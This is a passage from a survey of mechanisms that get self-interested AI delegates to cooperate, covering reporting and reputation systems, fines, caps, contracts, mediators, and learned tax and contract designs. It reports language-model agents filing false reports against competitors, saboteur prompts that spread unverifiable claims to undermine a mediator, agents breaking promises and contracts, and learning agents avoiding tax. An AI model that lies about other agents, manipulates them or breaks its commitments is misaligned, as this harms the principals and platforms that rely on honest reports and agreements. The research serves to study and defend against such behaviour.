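The first mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. The agents trained on bad data broke the norms more often than the good ones, despite prompts to follow them. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports. One agent wrote that it would report a seller because the seller's product was "a direct competitor to mine". As a result, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The same happened when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

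In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' interests. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. A fisher gains most from the removal of those who take too many fish, because overfishing reduces the stock everyone depends on. So the bad agents had a selfish reason to report accurately.

This explanation fits the trained agents but not the prompted ones. Agents told to win at all costs made so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds. False reports also didn't become more common among the trained agents when there were more competitors. The chatbot environment may also have encouraged abuse, since every agent's prompt asked it to consider its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent. A platform therefore shouldn't rely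 on shared interests alone to prevent false reports.

### Weighing reports by reliability

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other mechanisms. The first, Checked, had a small language model examine each report and removed the target only if the model confirmed the violation. This helped, but there was still no penalty for a false report (s = 0 in the deterrence condition), so lying was worthwhile if it had any chance of success. The second, Backfire, also removed the author of any report that the checker rejected. This deterred or eliminated persistent liars, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes or whose accurate reports the checker had wrongly rejected.

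The third mechanism, RepVote, gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. When an agent makes a report, the platform adds the agent's reliability to a running total for the target, and it checks the target once the total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the agent's score falls to 1/2, and it needs support from someone else. After each check, the platform updates the scores of everyone who reported the target and sets the total back to zero.

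An agent can cheat this system by mixing false reports with accurate ones. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its score stays above 2/3 in the long run. The fourth mechanism, EscRepVote, prevents this by making each false report count more than the one before:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows what this does to an agent's score:

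| False reports | RepVote: score with no accurate reports | RepVote: accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 | EscRepVote: score with no accurate reports | EscRepVote: accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Ye and Steinhardt prove that under the escalating version, the score of an agent that keeps making false reports at any fixed rate eventually falls to zero. The proof assumes a single agent with a fixed strategy and a checker that makes no mistakes. It also suggests a weakness on a platform that runs for years, where even a careful agent's occasional mistakes will add up in the same way.

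#### How often each mechanism removed the wrong agents

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by the share of rule-breakers each one removed (correct removals) and the share of agents that never broke a rule but were removed anyway (false positives). At the same rate of correct removals, their best mechanism had half the false positives of the simple one. They also gave each mechanism a single overall score, where 1 means it did no better than random removal and higher is better.

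| Mechanism | Marketing, trained bad agents | Chatbots, trained bad agents | Fishery, trained bad agents | Lowest score in all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which combine the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent. Backfire did best in all three environments when the prompt explicitly told bad agents to abuse the reports, because those agents filed so many false reports that it soon removed them. But with trained bad agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire did worse than random removal. In the marketing environment with agents told to win at all costs, it removed about as many rule-breakers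 as EscRepVote by the end, but with about twice the false positive rate. A platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

These scores measure how well a mechanism identifies rule-breakers, not whether the threat of removal made anyone behave better. Deterrence would have been difficult anyway, because agents saw which agents had been removed but not why. Removal is also a harsh penalty for a doubtful case. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder ones, such as a temporary suspension or a limit on how often an agent can act.

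### Rules that delegates write themselves

So far, a platform or a researcher has set the rules and penalties, but delegates could also write their own. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents agreed among themselves with rules from an outside optimiser. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a common fund, or trading. In each game, an overseer regularly eliminated the agent that was doing worst.

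Some groups began without rules and deliberated every ten turns. Each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group decided on by majority vote. The optimiser was a language model that rewrote the rules 30 times between trial runs and kept the versions that scored well. The score rose with productivity and survival and fell with conflict, and its practical maximum was about 0.6.

| Game | No rules | Deliberated rules | Optimised rules |
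|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Common fund that multiplies contributions by 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In the common-fund game, each agent received 10 tokens per round and could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent. The optimised rules told agents to contribute all 10, announce that they would, and spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. None of the 30 deliberating groups adopted such a rule. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members and that this explains much of the difference in performance.

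The agents' own rules included penalties in 29 of the 30 groups, such as a 5% reduction in an agent's share of resources. But the agents expected the system to impose these penalties, which it had no means of doing. The groups were willing to prescribe penalties but not to make their members pay for imposing them. This is the second social dilemma again. The overseer made it worse in the common-fund game, because punishing cost money and the overseer eliminated the poorest agent.

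It is also doubtful that punishment explains the optimised rules' success. In the paper's results for the common-fund game, agents spent nothing on punishment in any run. The threat of punishment may have been enough to deter free-riding, or the agents may simply have followed the instruction to contribute 10. A test with that instruction alone would distinguish between these explanations. The optimiser also had some help, since its prompt explained the free-rider problem and a second prompt asked the evaluating model to consider whether a set of rules used punishment well.

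Another weakness of the optimised rules was that they worked poorly when the payoffs changed. Niranjani and colleagues kept the rules the same but lowered the multiplier in the common-fund game to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. Agents with the optimised rules scored 0.48, compared with 0.51 for agents without rules and 0.54 for those that deliberated. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and write rules to suit it. A platform that takes its rules from an optimiser should rerun the optimiser when the payoffs change.

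### When to block the action instead

A platform can avoid many of these problems by making the forbidden action impossible. The legal economist Steven Shavell compares this approach with penalties for human offenders in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). In his example, a city wants to stop people from polluting a reservoir. Polluters are hard to catch, so fines would have little effect, but a fence is cheap and keeps everyone out. A cap on each account in the computing pool works the same way. The owner doesn't have to detect anything or decide who is guilty, and even a delegate that ignores fines can't exceed the cap.

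Prevention is also better if the offender has little to lose. Removal only takes away future earnings, so a delegate loses little if it can return under a new name and nothing if it is in its last round. If prevention is impossible, it can help to penalise the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm, as Shavell shows. Suppose an act earns someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm occurs must be at least 500 to deter the act, and the offender may not have that much. A penalty that always follows the act needs to be only 50.

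The case for a hard limit is stronger when the harm is irreversible. A fine imposed after the act can't restore a deleted archive or take back a leaked customer list. Fines also fail to deter some offences. None of the twelve models in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment complied under every condition. Noncompliance may be tolerable for a toner order, which the company can cancel. The platform should block actions that nobody can undo, or require a person's approval for them.

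Sanctions are better when the authority can't tell in advance which actions will do harm, or when prevention is too expensive. Shavell's example of the second case is putting a police officer in every car. A hard limit also blocks worthwhile exceptions. In the two-firm game, a cap at half the pool blocks the urgent job that would earn one firm 3 and cost the other 2, while a fine of 8 with a 25% chance of detection allows it. The owner could use both, with a fine for moderate overdrafts and a cap at the level where the whole pool would stop working.

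## Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Caps remove actions, and fines attach an outside penalty to actions that remain. Principals can also leave the original actions unchanged and add to the game, for example with a contract for payments between players, a mediator that can act for them, or further rounds in which others can respond to a delegate's earlier actions. Each of these additions can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish delegates.

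### Four additions to the two-firm game

Suppose firms A and B sign a contract that makes a firm pay the other 2 whenever its delegate overdraws the computing pool. If both overdraw, the payments cancel out. The payoffs become:

| | B's delegate cooperates | B's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A's delegate defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each firm now gets 2 if its own delegate cooperates and 1 if it defects, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, because defecting gains only 1. Unlike a fine, the payment stays between the two firms, so one made by mistake doesn't reduce their combined profit. Both firms have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player promises without the other's consent don't produce cooperation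 in the prisoner's dilemma.

A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for any delegate that asks it to. Suppose the pool's owner runs one with a published plan. If both delegates hand over their choice, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that one. Firm A's payoffs are then:

| | B's delegate hands over | B's delegate cooperates | B's delegate defects |
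|---|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate hands over** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A's delegate cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A's delegate defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Handing over to the mediator is never worse for a delegate than defecting, and it is better if the other delegate hands over too. The mediator achieves the same result as the instruction "cooperate if the other delegate has this same instruction", but neither firm has to inspect the other's instructions.

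Repetition requires no third party. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that both delegates follow a strategy called grim punishment: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A delegate that always cooperates expects a total of 2/(1 − δ). One that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

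which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If δ is 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, so cooperating earns 10 and defecting immediately earns 7. The delegates must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would defect in it, which would leave no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

If partners change every round, the victim of a defection can't retaliate, but the defector's later partners can if they hear about it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a donor can give up c so that someone it will never meet again gains b. If everyone can see all past actions, cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as δ is at least c/b. In the two-firm game, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other firm 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. If only the two participants know what happened, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium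 is for everyone always to defect.

A reputation system also has to distinguish cheating from punishment, because a delegate that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat gets a defection on its own record. Tewolde and colleagues solve this in their proof with a rule that a player loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply the rule, a delegate needs to know about its partner's earlier partners, and their partners in turn. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Hilbe and colleagues in which well-known rules of this type could become unstable once players had private, noisy or incomplete information and so saw different things.

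### What the theory guarantees

CoopEval's Theorem 1 covers all four additions, for any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. With a contract or a mediator, the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same is true with repetition, or with reputation based on full histories, if the chance of another round is high enough. In each case the players do their part in the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates.

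The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the better outcome, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If B's delegate rejects every contract, ignores the mediator and defects in every round, A's delegate can do no better than defect as well. A cap or a reliable fine of 2 removes that equilibrium, but someone with authority over the pool has to impose it, whereas the firms can adopt a contract themselves.

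### CoopEval's comparison

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether six language models, again playing for their own points, find the cooperative equilibrium. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a fund that multiplied contributions by 1.5. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

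The researchers collected over 50,000 decisions, running every combination of models three times in the settings with fixed partners. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and models saw the last three rounds. One reputation system showed a partner's own record, and the other also showed the records of that partner's past partners and of their partners. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and they then played under the winning design.

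The table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Addition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
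| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts came first overall, but almost all of their lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to hand their choice to the winning mediator, and with three players, at least one is more likely to refuse. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that handing over its choice was best, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Most models accepted the winning contract, after which their choice was simple.

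The players also needed a good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for every player to hand their move to the mediator. That share was about 22% lower in the other two games. One sound proposal was often enough, because the players could select it by voting.

#### Why reputation did badly

Reputation was the least effective addition, and showing more of the history made it even less effective. Models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They cooperated more with partners that had cooperated, but still less than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff under the simpler system from 1.54 to 1.32, although in theory it should make cooperation easier.

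Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models understand some mechanisms more easily than others. A contract states the new incentives outright, while under a reputation system each model has to interpret a history of play. He adds that the models had no way to agree on a shared norm for judging that history in CoopEval's reputation system, and that other versions might do better.

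Zhu and colleagues' experiments support this suggestion. Eight models played the donor game with a heavy weight on the future. Without shared information, six never cooperated, and the highest cooperation rate was 36%. When each recipient could post a public comment on the donor, in one of five tones, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model. It fell sharply when the researchers replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0 and didn't say which was good. A comment such as "selfish" conveys a judgement as well as a fact, which may help a group settle on one standard. But this game differed from CoopEval's in its payoffs and in how much the future counted, so the comments may not explain the whole difference in results.

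Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the comments with their own experience. A false comment could only influence other agents' decisions. False reports did more damage in Ye and Steinhardt's simplest system, where a single report was enough to remove an agent.

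### Selection among models

Principals will probably replace delegates that earn too little. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* points out that if deceptive strategies earn more, the agents in use could become more exploitative whatever their original objectives. Researchers often study this with replicator dynamics, in which a type that earns more than average becomes a larger share of the population and one that earns less becomes a smaller share. CoopEval's version runs for 1,000 generations. In each one, it multiplies every AI model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

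Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the two-firm game and half always defects. With random partners, cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the mix, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by about 10.5% per generation. After 50 generations, fewer than 1% of the population are cooperators, and the average payoff has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.

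Now suppose each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the cooperators use grim punishment. Two of these punishers earn 2 each per round. A punisher that meets a defector loses the first round and defects from then on, averaging 0.8 per round to the defector's 1.4. In an even mix, punishers average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, so selection now favours cooperation. But if punishers start as less than a quarter of the population, they earn less than defectors and die out.

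Contracts and mediators have no such threshold. A delegate that uses a contract or mediator gets a payoff of 2 with another delegate that does the same and 1 with a defector, while a defector gets 1 with everybody. Delegates that use them therefore have an advantage even when there are only a few, although it is small while they rarely meet each other.

CoopEval's results followed this pattern. Selection lowered the average to 0.02 in the games with nothing added, but raised it to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 fell from second-best earner to second-worst as the mix of models changed. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't apply the method to reputation, because a model's payoff there depends on a group of changing partners.

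These simulations started with equal shares of six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some of them deliberately aggressive. Cooperative strategies usually did better, but in some conditions the aggressive ones persisted or took over. The near-perfect score for repetition may therefore depend on the makeup of the starting population.

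### A market where contracts did worse

Contracts were less successful in a richer setting. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so the agents had to barter. An agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. The researchers added 16 agents that always cheated, in three waves over 200 rounds. The table shows the average total earned by an honest agent:

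| Addition | Total |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court, for a fee | 852 |
| Punishment at the punisher's own expense | 685 |

The market without additions did well because agents already had many of the benefits of repetition and reputation. They traded with the same seven to nine neighbours throughout, saw each partner's record and could warn everyone about cheats. Contracts had less to add here than in a single round between strangers, and they slowed trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts and 12,563 without any addition. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They also broke 21% of those that came due. The penalty for breaking a contract was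 always 6, the value of two units of a good, so it may have been too small to deter cheating on large trades.

The mediator was free to use and carried out a trade as agreed if both sides used it. Ng and Shen then added cheating agents with prompts written to undermine it. The most effective prompt told the cheats to cite real trades and add claims that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The cheats also wasted other agents' time with tempting offers. Honest agents became suspicious and traded less with each other, which the mediator couldn't prevent because it only secured trades that both sides had agreed to make. This drop in trade was the main reason honest agents earned 13% less.

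Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. In one test, a simple sabotage prompt raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. The researchers think the saboteurs provided useful extra trade, but the increase may also reflect variation between runs.

### Contracts that delegates write themselves

Delegates may also need to negotiate the terms of a contract in ordinary language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game in which two players cross coloured squares, giving up a chip of the same colour for each. Each player starts with chips of mostly one colour, so it may need the other to give up chips for some of its squares. Promises to do so weren't binding. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke about a third of these promises on average.

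In other games, the players could negotiate a contract before starting. In one version, another model turned the agreement into code that made the payments automatically, and a player without enough chips to pay scored zero. In the other, a model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one.

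The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, often slightly too few. With coded contracts, players made further deals to cover the rest. With ordinary-language contracts, they proposed half as many further deals, and when they rejected one, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary. Writing the terms as code therefore seems to have helped partly by showing players what they had not yet agreed, which made it easier to fill the gaps that any contract leaves.

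Contracts also changed who gained. On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contract raised that player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player, who had little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues tried a third version, in which players could promise each other points for reaching the goal. The weaker player could then offer points for help, but on 39% of these boards only one player received any points. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

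### Payments, trust and identity

A contract needs someone to verify what happened and collect the payment. In the experiments, the software did both. Two firms would need a court or a platform that holds a deposit for this. The deterrence condition for fines applies too, so if the firms can prove only half of all overdrafts, the payment has to be at least 2 instead of 1.

A mediator needs control over the action and a plan that it can't change after the delegates hand over that control. If the pool's owner ran the mediator and secretly favoured firm A, firm B would be worse off than if its delegate had defected. The owner could reduce this risk by publishing the mediator's code and letting both firms check that the mediator is running it.

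Repetition and reputation need no payments, but they require a delegate to keep the same identity from one round to the next. Wyse and colleagues note that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. A platform could instead attach the record of an agent's behavior to its principal, as long as the principal can't easily open a new account.

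All four additions can support collusion as easily as useful cooperation. Two petrol stations could sign a contract requiring either one to pay the other if it undercuts the other's price, or let one pricing program act as mediator for both. Tewolde proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each such system, similar to the documents AI companies release with their models. The card would list what the system requires, how it performed and which safety failures testers found.

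### Mediating the choice of delegate

A mediator can also step in earlier, when principals choose which delegates to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game of its own. In one example, two firms each pick a strong or a cheap model to negotiate for them, and the second can improve its bargaining position by adding a tool that looks up market prices. Both firms choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm loses slightly and might object.

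A platform can sometimes change what principals choose by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two principals must choose between free text and a fixed format for their delegates' messages. Each gets −2 if they choose differently. If both choose free text, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to anyone who chooses free text while the other doesn't. Free text is then better for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and nobody collects the bonus. The principals have to believe that the platform would pay, and the platform has to know their payoffs well enough to set the right amount.

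Madmon and Tennenholtz also calculated which models two self-interested principals would choose, using data on how 13 older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had performed when bargaining with each other. Limiting both principals to certain Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and offering vouchers if both principals followed the recommendation, would raise it by 30%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff.

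The first of these gains depended on leaving one Gemini model out of the selection. With that model included, the principals could also settle on an equilibrium worse than the one they started from. To get the selection right, a platform would need up-to-date results for every pair of models and would have to repeat the calculation whenever a developer released a new model.

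## Rules for delegates that keep learning

A delegate that learns from experience may respond to a new rule differently after a month than it did on the first day. The principal therefore needs to know how delegates will behave once they have adjusted to the rule. Much of the research on this problem uses simulated agents that learn by trial and error and are far simpler than language models.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, that depends on the result. It gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn this way at the same time in the same environment, so each has to adjust to others that are still changing.

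### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Cooperation is a single choice in the two-firm game, but in a sequential social dilemma it is a way of behaving over many steps, which the agents have to discover. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines such a game by three conditions. First, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Second, a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors. Third, a player gains by defecting when few others cooperate (fear), when most others do (greed), or in both cases. The prisoner's dilemma involves both fear and greed, while a stag hunt involves only fear.

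Researchers often use two games about picking apples:

- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that the agents pick bare never recovers.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing by itself.

Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to strip the orchard in Harvest and leave the river dirty in Cleanup.

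### Judging a rule after agents adapt

Designing a rule for learning agents is a problem with two levels. The agents look for the behaviour that pays best under the rule, and the designer looks for the rule under which that behaviour has the best results. Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, describe a general method that works roughly as follows:

1. Let the agents practise under many random rules (optional).
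2. Choose a rule.
3. Let the agents learn until their behaviour settles.
4. Measure the result, such as the agents' total reward.
5. Use the result to choose a better rule, and return to step 2.

Suppose the two firms' delegates have learned to overdraw the computing pool, and the owner then introduces the charge of 2. On the first day they still overdraw, and each firm's payoff falls from 1 to −1. Once the delegates learn to keep to their halves, each firm gets 2. An owner who judged the charge by its first day would abolish a rule that works. An owner could also make the opposite mistake and keep a rule that works only until the delegates find a way around it.

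Step 3 takes a long time because every rule needs its own round of training. A designer can save time by adjusting the rule while the agents are still learning, but this makes the process unstable. When the rule changes, so does the behaviour that earns the most reward, and as the agents adapt, the best rule changes too. Both sides also have to experiment, so each learns partly from choices the other made only as a trial.

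### Taxes for a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applies two-level learning to income tax. In its simulation, 4 or 10 agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that earn 10 to 30 coins each, depending on the builder's skill. An agent's reward rises with its income and falls with the work it does. A government program sets rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Its inputs include the agents' incomes but not their skills. In one version, it learns to maximise equality multiplied by total income.

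To keep training stable, Zheng and colleagues first let the agents learn without taxes for tens of millions of steps. The government then set highly random rates, at first no higher than 10%, so the agents learned to respond to many tax systems before the government began optimising the rates. This second phase took a billion steps.

In a one-step economy, the learned taxes closely matched economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal in that setting. In the more complex economy, they beat the formula on equality times income by over 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. But in the simulation, a higher rate in the second-highest bracket made the most skilled builder buy less material, so the poorest agents, who sold it, earned less.

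The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. On average, the learned schedule taxed middle incomes most heavily and some higher ones lightly. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and zero otherwise. An agent that earns 150 in each of two years pays 110, while one that earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60. The agents did not shift income this way under a schedule based on US federal tax, whose rates rise with income. The learned taxes still performed better than the alternatives, because the government had trained against agents that avoided tax.

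The results depend on the simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2026 review, notes that the ranking of tax systems changes with the measure of welfare, and that the agents can respond only with actions the model includes, so they can't emigrate, for instance. An earlier paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax on people recruited online. In simulation, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and income by 16%. With people, the tax did about as well as Saez's formula on that trade-off, but better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor.

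#### Simpler and cheaper designers

Later work suggests that much of this machinery was unnecessary. When Gasztowtt and colleagues hid all information about the economy from the government program, its performance didn't change. So in that simulation, a fixed tax table would have done as well as rates that respond to events.

They also compared several kinds of designer in other games. In Harvest, the designer taxed agents according to how many apples they had recently picked. In Cleanup, it set separate payments for picking, cleaning and everything else. The simplest designer, ε-greedy, usually repeated the best rule it had found so far and occasionally tried a random one. Two others were language models that read a description of the game and the results of earlier rules, then proposed a new rule. In every case, the agents subject to the rules were ordinary reinforcement learners.

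| Designer | Harvest: steps needed | Harvest: final score | Cleanup: steps needed | Cleanup: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | 984,000 | 44.7 | 2,465,000 | 43.9 |
| ε-greedy | 587,000 | 44.0 | 2,003,000 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000 | 46.4 | 90,000 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000 | 44.4 | 89,000 | 39.2 |

The steps cover only evaluating the rules, not training the agents. The AI Economist earned its high score in Cleanup by raising the payment for cleaning further than the language models usually did. The language models avoided extreme values and tended to make small changes to rules they had already tried. But they needed far fewer trials, partly because they could draw on general knowledge. They did much worse without the description of the game.

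Designers can also save trials by predicting how agents will react. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer agents' hidden traits, such as building skill, from their behaviour and to forecast their responses to a rule. The designer could then practise on the forecasts. In the AI Economist's tax game, this method produced about as much income as standard reinforcement learning and considerably more equality.

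### Contracts between learning agents

Learning agents can also set rules for themselves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. If every agent accepts it, the software makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

The paper's main theorem is stronger than the one in *CoopEval*, which left mutual defection as a possible equilibrium. If a single agent makes the proposal and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total welfare. An agent can't credibly threaten to reject every contract, because it would do better to accept any contract that improves on having none. But the theorem requires each agent to vote as if its vote were decisive. Otherwise, two agents that both reject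 every contract are also in equilibrium, since neither can bring one into force alone.

The theorem also implies that the proposer takes the whole gain. In the two-firm game, A could propose the payment of 2 for each overdraft plus a signing fee of just under 1, paid by B. Both delegates would then cooperate, and A would get almost 3. B would accept because it would get slightly more than the 1 it earns without a contract. A limit on transfers could make the split fairer but might reduce total welfare. If more than one agent can propose, the guarantee no longer holds.

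Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with 2, 4 and 8 agents in five games, including Harvest, Cleanup and one in which an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through. When agents learned to negotiate and play at the same time, contracts often failed in the larger versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The researchers therefore split the training in two. The agents first learned to play under random contracts, much as the AI Economist's agents learned under random taxes. They then stopped changing how they played and learned which contracts to propose and accept.

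With this method, total welfare in the three more complex games nearly always matched or exceeded that of a single program controlling every agent. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and selfish agents did best. But the researchers wrote the terms of each contract, such as a payment for every piece of waste removed, and the agents chose only the amount. Contracts would be harder to learn if agents also had to work out which behaviour to pay for.

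### Paying agents to cooperate

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the money comes from outside the group. A program promises the agents payments and tries to maximise their total welfare at the lowest cost. The paper calls this program the principal, but "sponsor" is clearer here because the agents don't act on its behalf.

The basic algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best behaviour under the current payments and finding the sponsor's best payments given how the agent responds. For one agent and a game of T steps, Ivanov and colleagues prove that this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The first round settles the last step of the game, the next settles the step before it, and so on back to the start. The proof assumes exact calculations, but learned approximations came within 1 to 2% of the sponsor's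 best result in randomly generated games.

With several agents, there may be many equilibria, and the agents may not learn the one the sponsor wants. The researchers therefore looked for payments that make the recommended action best for each agent whatever the others do. In the two-firm game, a sponsor could do this by paying slightly more than 1 to each firm whose delegate keeps to its half. It would spend about 2 to raise the firms' combined profit, before payments, from 2 to 4. The sponsor would have to pay every time the delegates complied, whereas a fine that deters overdrafts costs nothing to collect because nobody incurs it.

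Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so an agent that takes the other's coin gains much less than the other loses. With payments worth just over 30% of total welfare, the agents did as well as fully cooperative ones. The researchers then fixed the sponsor's strategy and trained new agents from scratch. Welfare stayed about the same, and the new agents followed the recommendations in 80 to 90% of situations.

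### Changing the agents' rewards instead

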